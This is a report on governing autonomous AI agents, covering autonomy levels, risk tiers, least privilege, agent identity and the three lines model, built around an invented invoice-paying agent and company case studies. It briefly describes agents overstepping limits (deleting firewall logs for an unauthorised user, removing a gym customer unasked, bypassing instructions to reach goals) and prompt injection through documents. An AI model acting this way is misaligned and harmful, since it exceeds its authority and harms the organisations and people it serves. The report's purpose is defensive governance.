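# Governance of agentic AI systems: oversight structures, challenge roles and risk management for autonomous decision-making

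## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. If someone asks a chatbot about an overdue invoice, it writes an answer, and a person reads it and decides what to do. An agent given the same request and access to the accounting system can look up the invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. Companies now let agents pay bills, change code and close customer cases without a person deciding each step. Governing these agents means deciding what each one may do, who answers for it, and how people test, monitor and stop it.

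Most of the methods for governing AI agents are decades old. Auditors, bank supervisors and security engineers developed them to control people and software, and many apply to agents with little change. Some fit badly because they assume a system's output goes to a person first.

### What counts as an agent

In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that "agentic AI" still has no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also acknowledges this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the framework, agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set.

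*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, offers a sharper test, which requires the system to plan, act, observe the result and repeat the loop. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a test for buyers, which classes a system as automation if people have fixed every step in advance, however complicated the steps. A program that reads each invoice with a language model and then runs it through a fixed list of checks is not an agent on either test. It would become one if the model chose the next check. In practice, IMDA observes, most company deployments combine fixed rules with some freedom.

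As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. In an eight-hour day, the agent processes 2,000 invoices, or one every 14.4 seconds. It takes about 20 steps on each, which makes about 40,000 steps a day. It may pay up to 5,000 euros without approval, and it sends 5% of invoices to a person, including any above that limit. A person therefore sees 100 invoices a day, and the agent handles the other 1,900 alone. If each of those were for 5,000 euros, the agent would pay out 9.5 million euros in a day without anyone approving a payment. The real total would be far lower, but the agent's permissions would allow that much.

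The invoice agent has the parts that IMDA lists for agents in general. A central model, usually a large language model, works out the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and rules, such as matching every invoice to an order. Memory holds what it needs from earlier work, for example that one supplier always bills in two parts. Tools let it search the orders, write to the ledger and send payments. Standard protocols connect it to those tools and to other agents. Controls on what it can do include access rights, software guardrails that check its behaviour and requirements for human approval. Logs record what it did.

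A language model by itself only produces text. A layer of ordinary software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into action. For example, the model writes a request to look up order 4417, the harness runs the search and returns the result as new text, and the model writes its next request. After some 20 rounds, the model requests a payment. If the amount is over 5,000 euros, the harness can hold the request for a person's approval, which makes this point an approval checkpoint. A limit built into the harness or the payment tool holds whatever the model writes, while a limit stated only in the instructions works as long as the model follows it. IMDA recommends the first kind wherever possible.

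### Action-space and autonomy

People tend to speak of a "more powerful" agent when they could mean either of two things. One is its action-space, the set of actions it can take, which its tools and its permissions on them determine. The other is its autonomy, meaning how far the agent, and not a person or a fixed procedure, decides what to do next. (The terms vary. The World Economic Forum says "authority" for something close to action-space, and some academics say "agency".)

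An agent's reach (what it can do) and its autonomy (how far it acts without a person) can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has very little reach and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has the reverse. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent, which might search and read any file on its own judgment but be unable to change one, or might be able to browse the web and rewrite files but need a person's approval at each step.

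An agent's action-space grows as it moves from a sealed test environment to the company's own systems and then to outside ones, and from reading data to changing it. A computer-use agent doesn't fit this scheme because it uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Its action-space is roughly whatever a person could do at that machine. If the manufacturer gave its invoice agent a browser instead of a payment tool with a built-in 5,000-euro limit, that limit would have to be enforced elsewhere, perhaps at the bank.

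Autonomy depends on how tightly the instructions prescribe the work and how much people take part in it. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement.

| Degree of human involvement | What the person does | The invoice agent at this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each of the 20 steps |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves every payment |
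| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, and deals with failures | A clerk decides the 100 invoices that the agent passes on |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the work, and may audit it afterwards | Nobody sees an invoice before the money goes |

The invoice agent's deployment as a whole fits "agent operates, human approves", since the agent has a limit and 5% of invoices go to a clerk. But the 1,900 invoices that never reach a clerk are in effect handled under "agent operates, human observes", so a single label for the agent can make the oversight of its typical action sound stronger than it is.

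Singapore's IMDA adapted the scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA left out the consultant, whom the agent asks for feedback and preferences but who may be unable to take over the work. On IMDA's scale, the approver is also a human. In the academic version, the "user" can be another AI system, so an agent that needs a second agent's consent for every payment would have an approver.

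Feng, McDonald and Zhang mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can change how often an agent must stop and ask without changing its model, tools or setting, and a very capable agent that consults its user before each action has low autonomy. This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it seems right, and it implies that a better model doesn't have to be supervised less closely. A company that builds its own agents can act on this more easily than one that uses agents inside a vendor's product, because the vendor may have already made the choice. How much autonomy a task should allow depends on its risk tier, which reflects how much harm a mistake could do.

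### What older oversight took for granted

Bank supervisors' definition of model risk reflects an arrangement in which a model produces an estimate and a person decides what to do with it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* refers to harm that may result from "decisions made based on model output". Many AI systems still work this way, including some that their makers call agentic. IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore in which several agents read a client's tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. The system does not decide whether to grant credit or accept the client, and designated reviewers validate the memo, which gives them a chance to notice errors in the draft.

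An agent with write access removes that moment unless its designers restore it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, and its foreign partners draw the same contrast in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) between generative AI, which makes content for people to use, and agentic AI, which acts without needing a person to intervene. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a news report of an assistant that took another customer off a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by over 30 countries, for the general point that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails.

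It would be wrong to exaggerate the difference between advising and acting. People sometimes approve a system's outputs without checking them carefully, and software acted unattended long before language models existed. But an agent decides its steps as it goes, so nobody has read them in advance, as someone could with a fixed program.

Older oversight also relied on the reviewed system staying largely the same. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, and the Federal Reserve then expects them to monitor it as products, clients and markets change. The guidance also allows for changes to the model itself, but much more can change in an agent. The vendor may update the underlying model. Someone in the accounts team may reword a line of the instructions, and Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes of wording. Agents also gain new tools, and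 their memory builds up, so the agent that handles an invoice in June has different material to work from than the one that passed its tests in March.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through the documents it reads. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so commands can be hidden in a document that the agent was only supposed to process, a technique known as prompt injection. ASD describes a phishing email that induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Any of the 2,000 documents that the invoice agent receives in a day could contain a stranger's commands, and a review of the agent in March cannot have covered documents that had not yet arrived.

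The last assumption concerns pace. Suppose a clerk who takes ten minutes per invoice starts misapplying a tax rule at 9 a.m., and a supervisor notices at 1 p.m. The clerk has processed 24 invoices by then. In the same four hours, the invoice agent has processed 1,000, and no person has seen 950 of them. IMDA warns that at such speeds unauthorised actions are hard to catch before they do harm, and that asking people to watch continuously can cause fatigue and automation bias, which means trusting an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants.

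Errors can also build up within a single task. If each of the 20 steps on an invoice has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 360 of the day's 2,000 invoices would then contain an error. At 99.9% per step, the number falls to about 40. These estimates are rough. An agent sees the results of its actions and may correct an error, which would lower the count. But an early error can also make every later step wrong, as in IMDA's example of a made-up stock level that leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

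### What carries over from managing people

The World Economic Forum compares adopting an agent to hiring an employee. In both cases, the organisation assesses what the newcomer can do, assigns duties, grants access, arranges supervision and expands the role as trust grows. The comparison largely works in practice. In announcing its guidance, ASD (2026) called for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, all of which are familiar to security managers.

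Limits on employees' permissions can be applied to agents almost unchanged. A new clerk does not get access to every system, and an agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves, since they could then use it to get around their own limits.

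Separating duties takes more care with agents than with people. In a well-run accounts department, the person who adds a supplier to the books does not also approve payments to it, so fraud takes two people. A company can copy this by letting one agent edit supplier records and another pay. But two agents on the same model may both accept the same forged letter, while two clerks are likely to differ in what fools them. The World Economic Forum notes that when many agents share a model, one flaw in it can reach all of them at once.

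Audit trails are useful for agents too, and in one respect they are easier to keep than for people, because software can log every step without relying on anyone's memory. Deciding whose name to record is harder. IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and wants the record to distinguish what the agent did independently from what it did on behalf of a named user. It also acknowledges that today's login systems, which typically assume one person per account, don't work well for an agent that serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

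The comparison does not extend to motive and liability. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. A manager can rely to some extent on a clerk's wish to keep the job, but the invoice agent has no such motive, so a named person has to answer for what it does.

### Two traditions to build on

The three lines model divides duties between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risk, and internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which owns the model, published a new version on 8 July 2026 to replace its earlier position paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged. First-line roles deliver the product or service and manage its risks; for the invoice agent, these roles belong to the accounts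 team and whoever builds and runs the software for them. Second-line roles, such as risk and compliance, provide expertise, monitoring and challenge. The third line, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance about how well the rest is working. According to the IIA's earlier text, the lines are roles rather than departments, so one team or even one person can hold both first- and second-line duties. There is disagreement about whether the model suits AI.

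Model risk management is how banks list, validate, monitor and govern the quantitative models they rely on, for instance to estimate loan losses. In the United States it rests on guidance that three federal agencies rewrote in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 text and is aimed chiefly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, validates each one and monitors it in use. Validation means assessing whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie, by examining its design and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. Throughout, models are subject to effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a system changed. The guidance is not binding, and a footnote in the Federal Reserve's text excludes generative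 and agentic AI from its scope as too new and fast-moving, so a bank that applies these methods to an agent does so by analogy.

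## What may an agent do without asking?

An agent's authority covers the actions in its power that it may take without a person's consent. The invoice agent, for example, can request a payment of any size but may complete only payments of up to 5,000 euros on its own. To set this authority, an organisation has to judge how much harm each kind of action could do, then turn that judgment into limits that hold even when the agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

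### Singapore's framework

IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is among the most detailed public guides to doing this. Singapore's minister for digital development announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. A starter kit for testing agents came out in October, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

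Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the government considers existing guidelines and regulations to cover agents and is reviewing how to strengthen them.

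Under the framework's four dimensions, an organisation should assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable users to act responsibly. Decisions about an agent's authority fall mainly under the first. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, describes this dimension as choosing suitable uses and limiting agents' powers. IMDA treats the four as a cycle, so an organisation that finds a fault during monitoring should return to its risk assessment.

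Risk here depends on impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). IMDA lists factors for each, and the table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Factor | Bears on | What raises the risk | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Work in which mistakes are costly | It handles money, so tolerance is low |
| Data access | Impact | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory keeps it | It sees suppliers' prices and bank details |
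| Scope of actions | Impact | Changing data as well as reading it; a wide range of tools | It writes to the ledger and sends payments |
| Reversibility | Impact | Actions that are hard to undo | Money sent to a fraudster may not come back |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent chooses its own steps | It chooses which check to run next |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | More steps, and more analysis at each | It takes about 20 steps per invoice |
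| Outside exposure | Both | Contact with systems or data that outsiders control | It reads documents from strangers |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | A vendor runs the agent and the company sees little of how it works | Low if the manufacturer built the agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents that hand work to one another | Low, since there is one agent |

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the last two factors were new in version 1.5. The list has no weights or cut-offs, so two careful companies could rate the same agent differently.

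IMDA accepts that agents may do fairly risky work within tight limits, but advises that a fixed workflow suits some jobs better. ASD and its partner agencies are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that rule, the manufacturer could let the agent match invoices to orders but would leave the payments to people. The rule is simpler than IMDA's approach, but it works only if a company can tell which tasks are low-risk. In the case that ASD publicised, the assistant did something it could not undo while booking a gym class, a task that sounds low-risk. A company therefore has to assess the individual actions an agent could take as well as the task itself.

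### How three companies draw the line

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT help-desk software with an agent that reads every internal request. IMDA reports that before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos uses the scores to assign each ticket type to one of three tiers.

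| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the employee who raised it, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

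The scheme is easy to understand, but the boundaries between its tiers are unclear. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, yet granting access usually means changing someone's permissions. Dayos presumably separates routine requests from sensitive ones. But the agent reads each ticket and decides whether to resolve it or pass it on, so if it mistakes a sensitive request for a routine one, it could act alone where the scheme requires a person. It is also debatable which actions count as reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can undo the reset but can't undo the disclosure of whatever the impostor read before the next audit.

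MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns each agent, rather than each ticket, to one of five levels of agency. The level depends partly on what the agent can do, how closely people oversee it and what data it can access. Agents on the lower levels go through a quick review, and those in the middle go through an established AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review by the company's enterprise architects and, where appropriate, testing. MSD has not yet enabled the highest levels and is first building software that enforces its policies while agents run.

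This puts the most scrutiny on the agents with the most freedom, though a single level for a whole agent can hide one dangerous permission among many harmless ones. A company could combine the two schemes, using levels like MSD's to decide how thoroughly to review an agent before approving it and tiers like Dayos's to decide what the agent may then do.

MSD's rule for agents built into software it buys is blunter. By default, they may act only within the vendor's platform, because the vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly there but not on actions that cross into other systems. If the manufacturer adopted this rule, an assistant in its email program could summarise a supplier's message but could not write to the ledger. The manufacturer would not have to score anything, which helps when it cannot see how the vendor's agent works.

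OCBC, a Singapore bank, keeps its agents furthest from a decision. At its subsidiary Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos but decide nothing about clients. Each agent has a narrow job, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking, and can start only when a predefined workflow calls on it. People review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and again at the end. A wrong figure could still influence the decision about a client if the reviewers miss it, so the safety of this design depends on how well they check the work.

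The companies submitted these accounts themselves at IMDA's invitation, and Dayos sells the platform its help-desk agent runs on. Dayos reports that it retired the old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. None of the three companies gives an error rate. The cases are therefore good evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but they provide little evidence that it prevents harm.

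### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

A tier protects the company only if the agent cannot exceed it, so the 5,000-euro limit belongs in the payment tool and not just in the agent's instructions. ASD warns that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, and a hidden command in an invoice could also override them. IMDA adds that users tend to word their prompts differently, while a company can define a system-level limit once for everyone.

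Software rules need something exact to test, such as an amount or a list of approved accounts. It is harder to write a rule that detects whether a message to a supplier is offensive, and IMDA accepts that a model may work better in such cases. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has built firm limits into an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other software cannot read or alter, checks every action against the credential. It blocks and logs anything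 outside the limits. It also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent works with reference codes and cannot leak account numbers.

Suppose base salaries come to 500,000 euros and the margin is 5%, so the ceiling is 525,000. A forged expense claim might fool the agent, but it could not make the agent send 600,000. The agent could still divide the right total wrongly between employees, or overpay by as much as 25,000 euros if the other limits didn't block it. If the director enters the wrong ceiling, the hardware will still enforce it. The ceiling limits how much the company can lose in a run, but other checks have to establish that each payment is correct.

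### Identity, permissions and the register

Software can enforce an agent's limits only if it can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a minister in Singapore's digital ministry, told Parliament in November that confidence in agents depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

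IMDA wants each agent to have a separate identity, and other systems should be able to verify that identity cryptographically. If several agents share one secret key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them. The thief's actions would then appear in the company's logs as a trusted agent's normal work, which ASD says can delay detection.

ASD illustrates the dangers of excessive permissions with a hypothetical agent much like the manufacturer's. A company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and, for convenience, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Under least privilege, the attacker would have gained much less.

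Least privilege also makes it harder for agents to coordinate across teams. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's collection, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for instance, warn engineers that an upgrade would clash with a marketing event. It gave its agent for outsiders a separate, selected set of data and had employees vet messages before they reached it. The invoice agent is also internal, but it reads documents from outsiders all day, so the stricter treatment suits it better.

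The minimum access an agent needs can also be hard to determine in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treat it as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. Meanwhile, IMDA advises organisations to grant narrow permissions that expire after a set time or session. The agent should not be able to pass these permissions on, and should be able to extend them only through a defined request.

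Permissions must also take account of the person an agent is acting for. In another of ASD's scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. An employee without administrator rights asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its powers for them.

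The remedy is to check both the agent's permissions and those of the person it acts for. The agent may take only the actions that are open to both, written *A* ∩ *H*, where *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *H* is the set open to the person. A sales representative who may view invoices but not pay them could ask the invoice agent when a supplier will be paid, but could not tell it to pay. When the agent processes the day's invoices without being asked, *H* is the set of actions open to the accounts manager who authorised it. The system should make this check at every request because, as ASD points out, an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never checked again.

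An agent register brings this information together. The entry for the invoice agent would name its owner and the department it acts for, and list its tools, payment limit, risk tier and the date its permissions expire. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agent identities, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs. A register works best when teams must register an agent before they can obtain credentials for it. Otherwise, the list is likely to miss the agents that nobody oversees.

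Singapore is trying versions of this itself. AsiaOne reports that the government's technology agency is developing an internal register of the AI agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with financial institutions on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. A national register is only a possibility so far.

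### Tiering the invoice agent

Dayos's three questions can also be put to the invoice agent's main actions. The answers here are as invented as the agent.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Can a person check each one? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier up to 5,000 euros, against a matching order | Small | Usually, through a credit on the next invoice | No, there are up to 1,900 a day | The agent pays alone, and a clerk audits a sample |
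| Pay a new supplier | Moderate | Perhaps not, if the supplier is fake | Yes, there are about 20 a day | The agent prepares the payment and a clerk approves it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Large | The record, yes; payments already made, perhaps not | Yes, there are two or three a day | None; a clerk phones the supplier on a known number and makes the change |

Some would dispute letting the agent pay known suppliers without asking. IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions that may require a person's approval, though elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount. The manufacturer allows these payments because it will deal with the supplier again and can usually recover a small overpayment. It has no such history with new suppliers, so their invoices go to a clerk and make up about 20 of the 100 that people already see each day.

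IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse once it has set off other obligations. This can apply to changing bank details, even though it looks like the mildest of the three actions because anyone with access can change the record back. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to replace the account number of a supplier that sends ten invoices a month for 4,000 euros each. The company would then pay the fraudster 40,000 euros a month, and every payment would go to a "known supplier" and stay under the limit.

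Ordinary payments are therefore low-risk only while the agent cannot edit bank details. If someone later let it edit them to save the clerks time, the rating for ordinary payments would be wrong too, even though the payments themselves had not changed.

A company can also make an action easier to reverse. If the manufacturer held all payments in a queue and released them at 5 p.m., a clerk who noticed a mistake at noon could cancel the payment without losing any money. This matters because monitoring can do little about harm that is already final. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists, proves that only prevention works against irreversible harm. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the action in time, which isn't true while a payment is still in the queue.

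### Where the scores mislead

The answers in the table are judgments, and the people who give them may have an interest in the result. A team that wants to deploy its agent quickly has a reason to call a mistake "small", so someone outside the team should challenge the scores.

The way a company combines its scores can mislead as well. Suppose it rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An invoice filed in the wrong folder might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while a fraudulent change of bank details might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both come to 5, so the company would treat them as equal risks. It is safer to put any action with a very high impact score in the top tier, whatever its likelihood score.

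Scores for single actions also leave out how losses add up. A fraudster who learned of the 5,000-euro limit could split a false bill for 49,000 euros into ten for 4,900 each. A model update that made the agent misread one currency could cause hundreds of small errors in a morning. Nagaraj and Lee define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. Ratings like Dayos's cover severity fairly well but don't measure blast radius separately. For the invoice agent, blast radius depends largely on how many payments it can make before somebody stops it. Dividing the work among ten agents would not solve this if all ten shared a model.

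Limits on totals help more. If the average payment the agent makes alone is 800 euros, it pays out about 1.52 million euros on a normal day, although its permissions would allow 9.5 million. A daily cap of 1.8 million would remove most of the difference but still leave room for 280,000 euros of bad payments. If the company also capped payments at 10,000 euros per supplier per day, a fraudster would need at least 28 supplier accounts to take the full 280,000 euros. Tighter caps would stop more fraud but hold up genuine bills on busy days. Terminal 3 can set a tight cap because salaries barely change from month to month, while a manufacturer's bills vary much more.

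### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk always remains after these measures. IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable, but in practice a named person has to make the decision and answer for it. At the manufacturer, the finance director is the natural choice, because the losses come out of her budget and she can narrow or withdraw the agent's authority. The engineers who built the agent can tell her how often it fails, but they should not accept the risk on her behalf.

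She needs figures to decide. Suppose one in 1,000 of the payments the agent makes alone is wrong, the average amount is 800 euros and the company recovers half of what it loses. With 1,900 payments a day, the loss would be about 760 euros a day, or 190,000 euros over 250 working days. Clerks who spent ten minutes on each of those invoices would need about 317 hours a day, or roughly 40 full-time jobs, so on these assumptions the agent is easy to justify.

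But the average assumes that errors occur a few at a time. If a fraudster took the full 280,000 euros available under the cap in one day and the company recovered none of it, it would lose more than in a year of ordinary mistakes. The finance director should therefore see both figures and the evidence for the error rate. Her acceptance should lapse after a fixed period, say six months, and whenever the agent gets a new tool or model. If she refuses, the company can lower the 5,000-euro limit until she is satisfied, or have the agent prepare every payment for a clerk to release.

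## Who should build, govern and challenge an agent?

The finance director has to judge the invoice agent's risk from figures that other people give her, and those people often have a stake in her decision. Suppose the accounts manager asks her to raise the agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 10,000 euros. Clerks handle about 30 invoices a day between those amounts. At ten minutes each, this takes five hours a day and costs 200 euros at 40 euros an hour. If the invoices average 7,000 euros and the engineers' error rate of one payment in 1,000 is right, the agent's errors would cost about 105 euros a day after recoveries, so the higher limit looks worthwhile.

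However, the engineers measured that error rate on invoices of up to 5,000 euros. Larger bills may have more lines, foreign currencies or special terms. If the agent got one in 100 of them wrong, mistakes would cost 1,050 euros a day and the company would lose money on the change. Nobody has lied to the finance director, but neither the accounts manager nor the engineers have much reason to question the error rate, because the manager wants to cut costs and the engineers want people to use their agent.

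Companies separate duties to manage this conflict of interest. People in technical roles build and run the agent. People in governance roles set policy, approve the agent's authority and own the risk. People in challenge roles try to show that the approval is wrong, for instance by asking which invoices were used to calculate an error rate.

Having different people build and challenge an agent would help even if everyone's incentives were perfect, because an engineer who forgot about foreign currencies while building the agent will probably forget them again while testing it. However, an outsider takes longer to understand the agent and may misjudge it, and independence is of little use if the challenger lacks the expertise or standing to be heard.

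### The three lines and the board

Companies can use the Three Lines Model to structure these roles, although the roles do not match the lines one for one. The engineers are in the first line, and so is the finance director, because she runs the activity and owns its risk. Governance is shared by the board, which decides how much risk the company will take, and the risk function in the second line, which writes the detailed policy. Challenge comes from the second line and, more independently, from internal audit.

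The IIA acknowledged in 2020 that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. A chief risk officer who answers only to a chief executive may hesitate to criticise an agent that the chief executive is relying on to meet a savings target. The IIA therefore allows heads of risk and compliance to report directly to the board as well, and notes that the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions.

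Internal audit has stronger protection. The board hires and fires its head, approves its plan and budget, and can meet its head without management present. Internal auditors do not give assurance on work they are, or recently were, responsible for. If they helped design the invoice agent's approval rules in the spring, a qualified outsider would have to audit those rules in the autumn.

That restriction is easy to break because a company's auditors are often the people who know most about controls. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the July 2026 version of the model addresses boards first and reaffirms that a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from the risk software company Protecht, raises the concern that a companion statement on risk management lets auditors do work that risk functions commonly do.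 It also doubts that safeguards will resolve every problem of auditors reviewing their own work.

The three lines of defense model emerged in finance around 2000 and spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers could adopt it. Responsibility for risk would start with the researchers leading individual projects, or the managers of individual products, and rise to the executive in charge of research or product development. A chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett found no public sign at the time that large technology companies or medium-sized AI laboratories used the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observed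 that developers commissioned outside tests of particular model capabilities, but found little evidence that anyone checked their governance as a whole.

Schuett also looked for evidence that the model reduces risk and found no high-quality study. The nearest evidence is a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, and it concerns internal audit alone. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but companies may have copied it from one another or adopted it because regulators recommended it.

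### Duties for the invoice agent

The table shows one way to divide the duties at the manufacturer. The internal audit and board rows follow the IIA's text fairly closely, while the other rows involve more choice.

| Role | Decides | May not decide | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner: the finance director (first line) | What the agent is for, and whether to accept the residual risk | To exceed the board's limit on losses, or to skip validation | Chief executive |
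| Engineers (first line) | How to build the agent and fix its faults | To raise a payment limit or approve their own release | Head of engineering |
| Security (second line) | Minimum security controls, and when to cut off access during an attack | Whether the rate of ordinary payment errors is acceptable | Chief executive |
| Independent validator (second line) | What to test, and whether the evidence supports the claims made for the agent | Whether to launch, or how to fix what fails | Chief risk officer |
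| Risk function (second line) | Risk tiers, and which changes need a new review | To accept the risk on the finance director's behalf | Chief executive, with a direct line to the board |
| Internal audit (third line) | What to audit, and when | How to design or run the agent's controls | Board |
| Board | How much loss the company will tolerate, and what no agent may do | Individual payments and settings, which it leaves to management | Shareholders |

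In this scheme, the accounts manager's request for a 10,000-euro limit would go to the validator before the finance director decided. The validator could take 300 invoices between 5,000 and 10,000 euros that clerks had already processed, about ten days' worth, and have the agent process them again without paying them. If the agent's true error rate on such invoices were one in 100, it would have only about a 5% chance of processing all 300 without a mistake. If it made four mistakes, the finance director could refuse the request or raise the limit only for the kinds of invoice the agent had handled well.

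The validator in this table has no veto. A veto would make the objections harder to ignore, but it would also turn a pass into a form of approval, and the finance director could later blame the validator for her own decision. Without a veto, she might disregard the four errors. A reasonable compromise is to let her overrule the validator only in writing, with a copy of the objection going to the board's risk committee.

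Security is hard to place in the table. The IIA lists information security among the areas second-line roles can cover, but a security team that also runs the agent's login system is operating a control, so someone else should test that system.

### Two published allocations

PwC Singapore has built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. IMDA's framework includes PwC's division of duties as a case study, alongside IMDA's own more general illustration.

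| Task | PwC Singapore | IMDA's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which uses are appropriate | Use case owner | Board members, executives and department heads |
| Advise on risks and controls | Technology risk management team | Security teams, which set minimum guardrails |
| Build and monitor the system | AI Factory, the in-house development team | Product teams |
| Test it before launch | No team named | Product teams |
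| Attack it to find weaknesses (red teaming) | No team named | Security teams |
| Check the output | Specialists who use the drafts | No team named, though users must report faults |
| Validate it independently | No team named | No team named |
| Audit the arrangements | No team named | No team named |

PwC's allocation of roles has several strengths. The use case owner remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. The AI Factory, rather than users, handles model changes through a standard process. The technology risk team gives the owner a view from outside the development team, although PwC describes the team's job as support and advice and doesn't mention a power to stop a launch.

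The specialists who review the drafts also provide some challenge, but to individual drafts and not to the system. If the agents kept relying on an outdated source, each specialist might correct one report without realising that 50 others contained the same mistake. A validator who compared many drafts would be more likely to notice. PwC may well have one, since it describes these duties as operating within a broader governance framework. Lacking a validator would also matter less here than for the invoice agent, because a person reviews every draft before anyone relies on it, while most of the invoice agent's payments are made before anyone checks them.

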